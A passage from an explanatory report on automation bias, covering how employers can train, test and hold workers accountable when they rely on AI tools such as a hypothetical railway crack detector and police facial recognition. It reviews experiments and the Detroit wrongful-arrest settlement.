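General lessons about AI may not be enough. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers, yet wrong recommendations still misled them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show whether the training helped.

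Practising on failures takes working time, and inspectors may need to repeat it as the memory fades. If half the practice images show errors, inspectors may also think the tool is less accurate than it is and start rejecting correct flags. The trainer should therefore include plenty of correct outputs and state the real error rates. With only ten missed cracks, the railway would soon run out of fresh examples, so it should save every new missed crack that inspectors or crews find.

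### Planting cracks among the images

Airports have a similar problem because very few bags contain a weapon. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a tool among other objects in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Many airports therefore use software that occasionally adds an artificial weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener does not report it, the software reveals it.

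A railway could do the same with old images of cracks. If it added two to the 200 unflagged images each inspector gets per shift, the inspector would see ten planted cracks and about one real one in five shifts. A check would then reveal a crack about 11 times as often. The railway would also learn how many cracks each inspector recognises.

Two extra images a shift take little time, but planting cracks has other drawbacks. Inspectors would see the tool "miss" 11 cracks where it had really missed one, so they need to know that most are planted. The planted cracks must also resemble those the tool misses, because obvious cracks on open track would only train inspectors to look for others like them. The software must remove each planted crack from the record before anyone sends a crew to it. Inspectors may also resent the practice if managers use the results to punish them.

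Planted cracks do not show inspectors whether they were right to dismiss a flag, but the railway can find out by sending crews to check a random sample of dismissed flags. If inspectors dismiss 470 false alarms and 9 real cracks, as in the earlier example, about one in 53 dismissed flags is a real crack. Making more than 50 site visits, on average, to find one crack is expensive. A second inspector could review the images first at lower cost, but might make the same mistake.

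### Deciding before seeing the output

The railway could also hide the tool's output until the inspector has judged the image. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also gave a rating, which was right for the first two cases and contradicted the evidence in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before making their own judgement, and the other half saw it afterwards.

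In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But the people who judged first then saw the AI's rating and could respond to it. At that point, only 43% of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had responded to the AI at the start.

The AI's wrong advice mainly made people unsure, and few simply copied it. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, 32 with "medium" and 10 with the AI's answer. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. People who judged before seeing the AI's errors made more accurate judgements of their own, but their final decisions were no better.

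Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to choose healthier replacements for ingredients in a meal. Those who decided before seeing the AI's wrong suggestions followed them less often and did better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before deciding for themselves.

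An independent first judgement is therefore useful, but the railway should not let the inspector simply replace it after seeing the tool's output. It should save both answers and send disagreements to a second inspector. Agudo and colleagues also suggest that a third party settle differences between the person and the AI.

Judging a case before seeing the AI can also reduce how much the tool helps. In the first experiment, 63% of people who saw the AI first were right in both of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 35% of people who judged first and had not yet seen it. This difference did not appear in the larger experiment.

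The practical drawback is greater. Inspectors who open only flagged images know the tool's output before they look. To hide it, the railway would have to mix in unflagged images, which would give inspectors more to judge. If they had to make a first judgement on every image, they would look at 10,000 instead of 585, and the tool would save them little work. The railway could limit the method to tunnels, where the tool is weakest, and a small random sample elsewhere, if inspectors have time.

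### When an update makes experience out of date

A new version of the software can make well-trained inspectors worse at their job. For example, an update might reduce the number of missed cracks from ten to nine but change where the misses occur.

| Version | Missed on open track | Missed in tunnels | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 10 |
| New | 6 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 9 |

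Inspectors have learned to check every tunnel image and to rely on the tool on open track. The number of missed cracks in images that nobody checks rises from two with the old version to six with the new one, so the railway could miss more cracks overall after installing a more accurate tool. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the person and the AI less accurate together, if the new errors occur where the person has learned to trust the AI.

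Fike and colleagues recommend that software help users to recognise when its performance has changed and to reconsider how they use it. Their review contains no test of an update notice, so there is little evidence on how well one works. A good notice would at least say what inspectors should change:

> The tool has new software from Monday. It now misses fewer cracks in tunnels (3 of 20 in our trial, down from 8) but more on open track (6 of 80, up from 2). Keep checking every tunnel image. Please also check the open-track images that the tool marks "second look". Your experience with the old version may not apply to the new one.

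The railway has to run another trial for each update, because the notice needs new figures. This may mean delaying an update that the supplier wants to install at once. If the supplier changes the software every week, the railway cannot test every version properly, and inspectors will probably stop reading the notices. The railway could accept updates only a few times a year, let inspectors practise on the new version's errors before each update, and save the notices for changes that affect their work.

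## Telling workers they are responsible

Practice images and trials of new software take time and money. It is much cheaper for the railway to tell inspectors that the crack-finding tool only advises and that they are responsible for the decision. The notice states who has the duty to decide properly, but the railway may also hope that it makes inspectors check the tool more carefully. There is a plausible theory for why it should, but experiments give mixed results.

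### Why people may check less when they share a task

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task that someone else is also doing. An inspector who works alone knows that nobody else will find a crack he overlooks. If a tool has already examined the image, he may feel that part of the job is done. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) explains that people may then put in less effort and accept the tool's answer as a shortcut. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* similarly argues that decision-support systems can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. If so, reminding people that they are responsible should make them check more.

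People monitor a task less closely when a machine is also monitoring it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, yet they followed 3.9 of the six on average. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

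These results fit the theory but do not prove it. A student could feel fully responsible and still stop watching the gauges because the aid is usually right and the joystick needs attention. A reminder about responsibility would not help much in that case.

Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias either. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone. In the same study, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

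### An error warning and a responsibility notice compared

Kupfer and colleagues compared a responsibility notice with a warning about errors. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine they worked in human resources. Participants chose the best five of ten applicants for a marketing job, then did the same for a job running a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each task.

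A supposedly AI-based dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the job. In each task it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages, which linked to more detailed pages and to transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

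All participants read basic instructions for the dashboard, and two groups read something more:

- The error warning explained how the AI had rated the applicants. It added that similar systems had made errors, so participants should check all relevant information before deciding.
- The responsibility notice said that the dashboard did not make the final decision. It cited the European Union's data protection law, told participants that they had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the selection, and said that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

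| Average per person | Basic instructions (28 people) | Error warning (33) | Responsibility notice (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Transcript pages opened, second task | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
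| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

People who read the error warning opened significantly more detail pages in the first task, and more transcript pages in the second, than people who read only the basic instructions. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on any measure of checking. Neither message led to significantly better choices.

The experiment is too small to show that employers should warn workers about errors but leave out the responsibility notice. The 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from 3.9 fewer detail pages to 8.2 more. The error warning added 6.9, which is within that range, so the notice may have worked just as well. Kupfer and colleagues compared each message with the basic instructions but did not report a comparison between the two. A simple test on their published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08, which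 is not quite significant.

The effect of the error warning is also uncertain. The researchers measured time, clicks and pages at several levels of the dashboard in both tasks, and only a few of these measures differed significantly. People who read the warning looked at more pages but did not spend longer looking. In the second task, each group averaged a little over five and a half minutes on the applicants' pages.

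The responsibility notice does seem to have affected what people said about themselves. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The average was 3.5 out of 5 in the responsibility group and 2.6 in the group with basic instructions. But only the responsibility group had read about this law, so they were more likely to agree. The railway could get equally misleading answers if it asked inspectors whether a notice had made them more careful.

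Both messages told people to check, but only the error warning gave them a reason to expect to find something wrong, which may be why it seemed to work better. An inspector who is legally required to check but believes the tool is nearly always right may do the minimum.

The task may have been too easy for the choices to improve, since every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. People who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants. This suggests that checking could matter more in a harder task, although careful people may simply be more likely both to check and to choose well. People who read the error warning rated their own decisions higher than people with basic instructions did, even though their choices were no better.

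The stakes were also low, since no real applicant lost a job. Participants had no other work waiting. A responsibility notice could have more effect on someone whose decision has real consequences, or less if that person has another 500 images to look at before the end of the shift.

### Experiments in which accountability helped

An earlier experiment had a clearer result. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in a flight simulation. Accountable participants made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others.

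Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students do a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance. The accountable students seem to have been less affected by the aid's mistakes, which is what an employer would hope for.

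However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots may already feel responsible for the aircraft, so telling them they are responsible may add little. The same could be true of experienced track inspectors.

Some of the pilots said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, regardless of what the researchers had told them. According to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers students and pilots, people who felt this way were more likely to verify what the automation did. This does not show that an employer can produce the feeling, or that the feeling caused the checking. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

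The experiments also differed in how real the accountability was. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier studies the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed during the experiment. Kupfer and colleagues' participants read about their responsibility on a printed sheet, in a room with up to five others. They may not have taken the promised questions very seriously, and nobody asked them to justify their choices. Kupfer and colleagues also note that people in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the group with basic instructions may have felt responsible too.

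### Accounting for the result or the method

Psychologists also distinguish between accountability for the outcome of a decision and accountability for the process that led to it. Railway inspectors who are accountable for outcomes have to answer for any cracked rail they pass, while those accountable for the process have to explain how they checked the image, whether or not the rail was cracked.

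When cracks are rare, outcomes are a poor guide to how carefully an inspector works. An inspector who accepts all 9,415 images that the tool passes, without looking at any, is right on 9,405 of them. A careful inspector could miss one faint crack and, by bad luck, a train could derail on it. Making inspectors accountable for their decision process avoids this problem, because the careless inspector would have no reasoning of their own to explain.

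Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this distinction could explain their result. They cite research in which people performed better when responsible for the decision process, but not when responsible for the outcome. The notice in their own study read "You are responsible for the selection decision", which sounds more like responsibility for the outcome.

The distinction between accountability for outcomes and accountability for process does not explain why these two experiments had different results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias by making people accountable for outcomes, namely accuracy and overall performance. Kupfer and colleagues also told people to expect questions about their reasoning, which is part of the process, but their notice had no significant effect. The distinction may still matter, because neither experiment was designed as a clean comparison of the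 two kinds of accountability.

In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI partner. The half who expected to justify their decision strategy took more time and shared more with the AI than the others did. This shows that expecting to explain a method can change how people work with a machine, but not that it helps them find the machine's errors.

The audience for an explanation, and when people learn they will have to give one, may matter as much as what they have to explain. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. Without knowing that, they cannot simply give the answer the audience would like. The railway can easily meet the first condition by telling inspectors in advance. The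 second is harder, since inspectors know their manager and probably know what the manager thinks of the tool.

### Agreeing with the tool to avoid blame

Workers who expect to have to justify a decision may choose the option that is easiest to defend, which is often the one the tool recommended. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often makes people try harder and decide better. But it can also lead to worse decisions, because people anticipate what a third party would prefer. A track inspector might expect a manager who bought the tool to accept "I followed the tool" as a justification but not "I thought I knew better."

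Fear of blame would affect flagged and unflagged images differently. In the earlier example, inspectors dismissed 470 of the 495 false alarms and nine of the 90 real cracks. If fear of blame made them dismiss only half as many false alarms, crews would visit 260 sound rails instead of 25. They would probably also find some of the nine cracks, so the railway might accept a little of this caution. But when the tool doesn't flag an image, inspectors agree with it by doing nothing, so those who are afraid to contradict it would be less likely to report any of the ten cracks it missed.

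A railway can unintentionally make this worse if its software requires a written reason only when the inspector disagrees with the tool, because agreeing is then safer and quicker. At two minutes per reason, an inspector would spend nearly 16 hours writing to dismiss 470 false alarms, but would have nothing to write if they sent a crew to every one.

Workers might also use a tool to avoid an unpleasant decision. Maasland and Weissmüller's *Blame the machine?* tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being a senior manager who had to predict how well ten software engineers would do as consultants. Some read that the best would be promoted, and others that the worst would be dismissed. They could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about as accurate as they were.

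Only 23% of participants used the algorithm. The share was 4.4 percentage points higher for dismissals than for promotions. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should delegate dismissals more often, but this difference was not significant. Watching the algorithm in ten practice rounds cut the share who delegated by about 15 points, as one would expect from the research on algorithm aversion.

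Maasland and Weissmüller conclude that people do not automatically use an algorithm to shift blame. But their participants had little blame to avoid, because nobody really lost a job and no participant had to face an angry colleague. The study was also about whether people would hand over a whole task, whereas inspectors decide image by image whether to agree with the tool. Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment also produced no firm evidence of defensive choices among participants who had to justify their choice of system.

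### Explanations and the feeling of responsibility

Explaining a tool's output might also affect whether inspectors feel responsible for the decision, because if they can see how the tool reached its answer, they may start to regard it as the one that decided. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 200 people online. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had most affected the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

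Participants then rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the result. People who found its reasoning clearer tended to consider it more responsible. Those who considered it more responsible were more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. On average, participants made this switch about once in the 12 cases.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so lead to over-reliance. The evidence that explanations shift responsibility is weak. People randomly assigned to see explanations attributed only slightly more responsibility to the AI than the others did, and the correlation of 0.10 is too small to rule out chance with 200 people. The stronger correlations are between people's own ratings, which they gave after the task. Someone might have called the AI responsible because they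 had followed it several times, rather than followed it because they considered it responsible.

Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer adopted slightly more of its wrong answers. But among people who trusted the AI equally and considered it equally responsible, those who found its reasoning clearer adopted fewer.

The researchers suggest displaying a sentence such as "Final decision authority remains with you" and asking users to justify changing their own answer to the AI's. They did not test either suggestion. The sentence is similar to Kupfer and colleagues' responsibility notice, which had no clear effect. Asking for a justification seems more promising, because users would have to give a reason for agreeing with the tool, which is normally the easy option.

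### Police officers and facial recognition matches

Police forces that use facial recognition to search for suspects have used a similar notice for years. A force may tell its officers that a match is only an investigative lead, which gives them someone to investigate but does not show that this person committed the crime. The officer is responsible for finding other evidence.

Detroit adopted such a rule in 2019. A letter from the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, quotes the policy, which says in capital letters that a match is not to be considered a positive identification. The letter also lists six American lawsuits over alleged wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches, three of them in Michigan.

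Robert Williams was one of the people who sued. Detroit police arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two children, for allegedly stealing watches from a shop. The software had wrongly matched his photograph with a picture of the thief. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that the search result that led police to him was marked in capital letters as only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

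Before the arrest, police also showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security consultant, who picked him out. But a line-up does not provide independent evidence if the suspect comes from a face search. The software selects people who look like the person in the picture, so a witness is likely to pick the same lookalike. The detective could think the line-up had confirmed the match when it had only repeated the error.

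The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that his lawsuit alleged the detective misled the judge by leaving information out of the arrest warrant application. The lawsuit also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the police said that general policies had guided officers then and that the department created a specific one after the incident. The department's policy requires three independent sign-offs before officers can use a match in an investigation, but these sign-offs approve the match and do not ensure that a detective looks for other evidence afterwards.

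According to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, a woman said in 2023 that Detroit police had wrongly accused her after a facial recognition search, when she was eight months pregnant, and the police chief announced new rules that August. The "investigative lead" rule was about four years old by then.

Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Besides the $300,000 payment, the settlement changed what officers may do:

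| Stage | What the earlier notice said | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| After a match | The match is only a lead | Police need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up |
| Before an arrest | The match is not a positive identification | Police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one |
| Enforcement | Left to the department | A federal court can monitor and enforce the terms for four years |

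The ACLU of Michigan gives the settlement's terms on line-ups and arrests and says it also covers police training. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports the court's role. The settlement is meant to stop police from getting warrants based on a lead that nothing else supports, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). Officers can still use the software to get a lead and then do "old-fashioned police work", as one of Williams's lawyers told Fortune (2024).

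The old notice described what a match was not, but left officers to decide what evidence would be enough. The new rules specify what other evidence officers need and when they need it. A supervisor can check whether an officer followed these rules without knowing whether the suspect is guilty, so the rules make officers accountable for the process. The old check failed at the line-up, and the new rules address that failure too.

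It is hard to tell whether this has prevented wrongful arrests. Only three were publicly known in Detroit by the time of the settlement, so even a few years without another would be weak evidence of an effect. The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without other evidence linking them to the crime, and that most of these departments had a rule requiring such evidence.

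These cases show that a notice does not reliably stop officers from treating a match as proof, and that a written rule is not enough if nobody checks whether officers follow it. A notice may still have some effect, but an officer who reads it, looks for other evidence and drops an innocent suspect does not appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper.

### A notice that asks inspectors to explain their checks

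The railway could likewise replace "You are responsible for the final decision" with something more specific:

> Before you dismiss a flag, compare the image with an earlier one of the same rail and note what you think the tool reacted to. Before you pass a tunnel image, look along the whole rail. Every week, an engineer from another depot will ask you how you checked ten images, five flagged and five unflagged, including some where you agreed with the tool. The engineer will not know what the crew found.

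This makes inspectors accountable for how they checked, since the engineer cannot judge them by the result. They also gain less by agreeing with the tool, because they may have to explain that too. They are less likely to know the views of an engineer from another depot than those of their own manager. Comparing the photograph with an earlier image gives them evidence that the tool may not have used. If they only looked at the same photograph again, they could repeat the tool's mistake, as happened with the line-up in Detroit.

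At three minutes for each image, the conversation would take half an hour per inspector per week. The railway could save time by discussing fewer images, but it should keep both flagged and unflagged ones. If the engineer asked only about dismissed flags, inspectors would learn to dismiss fewer of them and would have no more reason than before to look for cracks in unflagged images.

The notice should appear with the tool's error figures, because inspectors need a reason to expect errors as well as a duty to look for them. None of the experiments tested this combination on experienced staff, so the railway should try it at a few depots first.

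## How much control the worker really has

An inspector can follow the notice and compare a flagged image with an earlier one only if the railway has kept the earlier image and gives the inspector time to open it. People usually think it fair to hold someone responsible for a wrong decision if that person could have known about the error and could have changed the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, call these the epistemic condition and the causal condition.

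Suppose four cracked rails stay in service:

| What happened | Could the inspector have known? | Could the inspector have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flagged a plainly visible crack and the inspector dismissed the flag | Yes | Yes |
| The tool passed the image, and the railway shows inspectors only flagged images | No | No |
| The tool passed a tunnel image that the inspector had no time to open | Only that tunnel images are risky | No |
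| The inspector reported the crack, but a manager refused to send a crew | Yes | No |

Only the first inspector clearly meets both conditions. The test is what the inspector could have known. An inspector can therefore plead ignorance of tunnel errors if the employer never passed on the tunnel figures, but not if the inspector skipped the training on those errors.

Holding people responsible is also supposed to improve what they do next time. Blaming the second inspector cannot do that, because the inspector could not have done anything differently. It may do harm if the railway stops investigating once it has someone to blame and keeps hiding the unflagged images.

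### Time, information, skill and freedom to override

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an inspector needs 40 seconds to look at an image properly and the railway assigns 1,200 images per seven-hour shift. That leaves 21 seconds for each. The inspector can look properly at 630 images and rush or skip the other 570, or give every image about half the time it needs. Whoever set the workload decided that some images would get too little attention, even if the inspector's name is on every decision.

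Meyer describes the same trade-off for loans. An algorithm can process thousands of applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 applications an hour would take 83 people. If a bank employs only ten, they can carefully consider about one application in eight, so the bank cannot reasonably hold them responsible for careful decisions on all of them.

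Workers also need skill and information beyond the tool's output. A photograph is not enough if it does not show the crack.

Workers may be allowed to override a system but be deterred by the consequences of doing so. In 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software warned that a patient might have sepsis. She doubted the alert, because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood results. By her account, she could override it only with a doctor's approval and risked discipline if she was wrong, so she followed the protocol and took blood. When nurses risk discipline for wrongly overriding an alert but not for wrongly following one, a hospital cannot treat a low override rate as proof that they agree with the software.

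### Measuring the worker's share

The record of past decisions can show how much influence workers have. If the tool's output always predicts what the inspector does, the inspector's own judgement adds nothing to the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a number between 0 and 1:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

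Here Z is the action finally carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the tool's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical line means "given". H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all possible actions, and p(z) is how often each action z occurs. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is always the same has an entropy of 0. The formula gives the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the tool's part is known.

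For a tool that either flags or passes each case and leaves the decision to the worker, the formula becomes:

Worker's share = H(action given output) ÷ H(action)

Suppose the tool flags half the cases and the worker departs from it 10% of the time, equally often for flagged and unflagged cases.

1. The worker acts on half the cases overall, so H(action) is 1.
2. Once the output is known, the worker follows it with probability 0.9 and departs from it with probability 0.1. The remaining entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47.
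3. The worker's share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47.

If the worker departs from the tool only 1% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

The railway inspectors in the earlier example opened only the 585 flagged images and sent crews to 106 of those rails. Their share is also about 0.47, by coincidence, and all of it comes from the flagged images. The tool alone determined what happened to the other 9,415, including the ten with missed cracks. A railway that reported only the 0.47 would suggest that inspectors had considerable influence over missed cracks, when they had none.

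The worker's share also depends on how good the tool is. Douer and Meyer calculated it for an ideal worker who knows the tool's error rates and weighs its output correctly. If the tool was more than twice as good as the worker at telling the two kinds of case apart, this worker's share fell below 20%. So when an organisation buys a much better tool, a sensible worker contributes less to the decision, though the job description may still give them final responsibility for it.

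### Careful and careless agreement

Two inspectors each make the same decision as the tool 99% of the time, so both score 0.08. One examines every image and nearly always reaches the same conclusion as the tool, while the other accepts whatever appears on the screen and occasionally clicks the wrong button. The measure cannot distinguish them because it uses only the tool's outputs and the inspectors' actions.

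This measure also gives odd results at the extremes. A worker who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended would score 0, because the tool's output would predict every action.

Douer and Meyer's score measures causal responsibility, which is a person's contribution to the outcome. They distinguish this from role responsibility, which is the duty that goes with the job. The careful inspector scores low because the outcomes would have been almost the same without the inspection, but the inspector has still done the duty, so the score should not be read as a judgment of merit or blame. Douer and Meyer also average over many decisions and assume that the worker and the tool behave in a stable way, so the score cannot be used to determine who was responsible for one particular crack.

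For a single past decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other scores. The first compares three estimates of the probability of a fault: one from the tool's output, one from the worker's own evidence and one from both together. With D as a measure of the distance between two estimates, the formula is:

Worker's share of the information = D(both, tool) ÷ [D(both, tool) + D(both, worker)]

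If the worker's evidence points to the same probability as the tool's, the worker's share is 0.5. A worker who did not look has no evidence to add, so their share is 0. This separates careful from careless agreement if an investigator can establish who looked and what they saw.

The other score rates how reasonable the action was, given what the worker knew. In Douer and Meyer's example, one case in five is faulty, and the tool flags a case. The flag alone implies a 72% chance of a fault, the worker's own evidence alone implies 1%, and together they imply about 8%. The worker dismisses the flag, but the case turns out to be faulty. The worker supplied 79% of the information behind the decision but gets the full score of 1 for reasonableness, because dismissing the flag was clearly the better choice given the evidence.

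This agrees with ordinary judgement, because a careful person can be wrong 8% of the time through no fault of their own. But the reasonableness score has a weakness, which is that it depends on the units the investigator uses for gains and losses. In the example, where a correct decision gains 10 points and a missed fault loses 20, accepting the flag scores almost 0. Dividing all the points by 100 would raise that score to about 0.85.

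Roughly, *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) bases the degree of responsibility on how much an action raised the probability of harm, compared with the available action that would have made harm least likely. Suppose an inspector who opens an image recognises 70% of the cracks that the tool missed. Leaving an image of a missed crack unopened raises the chance that the crack gets through from 30% to 100%. An inspector who opens the image but overlooks the crack has not raised that chance.

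However, the inspector did not know that this rail was cracked. If one unflagged image in 940 shows a crack, skipping one image adds about one in a thousand to the chance of missing a crack. Skipping every unflagged image is much more serious, and skipping tunnel images is worse still for someone who knows the tunnel figures. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also considers what each party could know, and reduces the blame according to how burdensome the alternative decision would have been. That would reduce the blame on an inspector who would have had to work a double shift to open every image.

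### What the person using the tool and the person watching believe

Managers who judge a worker after an error usually see the decision and its result but did not make the decision themselves. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested whether watching a decision rather than making it changes how people see the worker's contribution. They put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, used the height of a rectangle on a screen to decide whether factory items were defective, with help from a red or green alert. The other sat behind and watched.

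Each pair did 100 trials with an accurate tool and 100 with a weaker one. The penalty was two points for missing a defect and one for discarding a good item. The last row of this table is calculated from the actors' average responses.

| | Accurate tool | Weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's own accuracy | 87% | 69% |
| Ideal worker's share | 12% | 69% |
| Actors' actual share | 49% | 81% |
| Actors' rating of their own share (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
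| Observers' rating of the actors' share (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Actors' accuracy with the tool | about 81% | about 69% |

With the accurate tool, the actors' share was four times what it should have been, and they would have made fewer errors by always following the alert. A high share therefore does not show that people are supervising a tool well, because they may be overruling it when it is right. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had already found that people who were poor at a task relied too little on a much better tool. People in that earlier work had no observers and behaved almost exactly as the actors did, so the audience probably did not cause the result.

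The observers noticed that actors contributed less with the accurate tool, but saw a smaller difference between the two tools than the actors did. Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may blame workers for errors when the workers were right to trust the system. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because the observers were students with no authority over anyone, they rated contribution rather than blame, and their ratings were not significantly higher than the actors' overall. Douer and Meyer also describe a more relevant study in a factory control room, where managers considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

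### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could prevent

Workers can also misjudge their own control. Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they watched a video, then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

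In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with only one permitted action felt significantly less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Among people who had a choice, having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

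Faas and colleagues see this as promising for safety, since a designer could remove dangerous options without making people feel less responsible. The last emergency suggests a more worrying interpretation. Participants with six actions felt more responsible for that crash than those with one, though neither group could prevent it. Their feeling was understandable, since they did not know that every action would fail, but it depended on how many actions they were offered rather than on any real control. An employer could give workers a choice between useless options and find that they readily accept the blame. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

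The restrictions also did little to improve performance. People given one action chose correctly more often in the first nine emergencies, but those given two did no better than those given six. Accuracy therefore improved only when the AI had in effect made the decision, which makes it hard to see what purpose the human overseer served.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the groups blamed the AI differently. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. In the results section, the difference is not significant for the developer, but it is significant for the AI (p < 0.01) between people with one action and people with six. The text does not make clear which of these two groups held the AI more responsible. All the participants were also supervising a simulation, and none risked losing a job over the crash.

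### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

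One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but also criticised their training, the procedures and the design of the control room. The operators controlled the pumps, so they met the causal condition, but it is much more doubtful that they could have known what to do with them.

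Studies of public opinion fit Elish's argument. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people considered an AI system's supervisor more responsible for a wrongful action, and the other parties involved less responsible, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. This is partly reasonable, since a supervisor who can intervene should answer for failing to. But it also means a company could reduce the blame it attracts by appointing a supervisor, even one who can't intervene.

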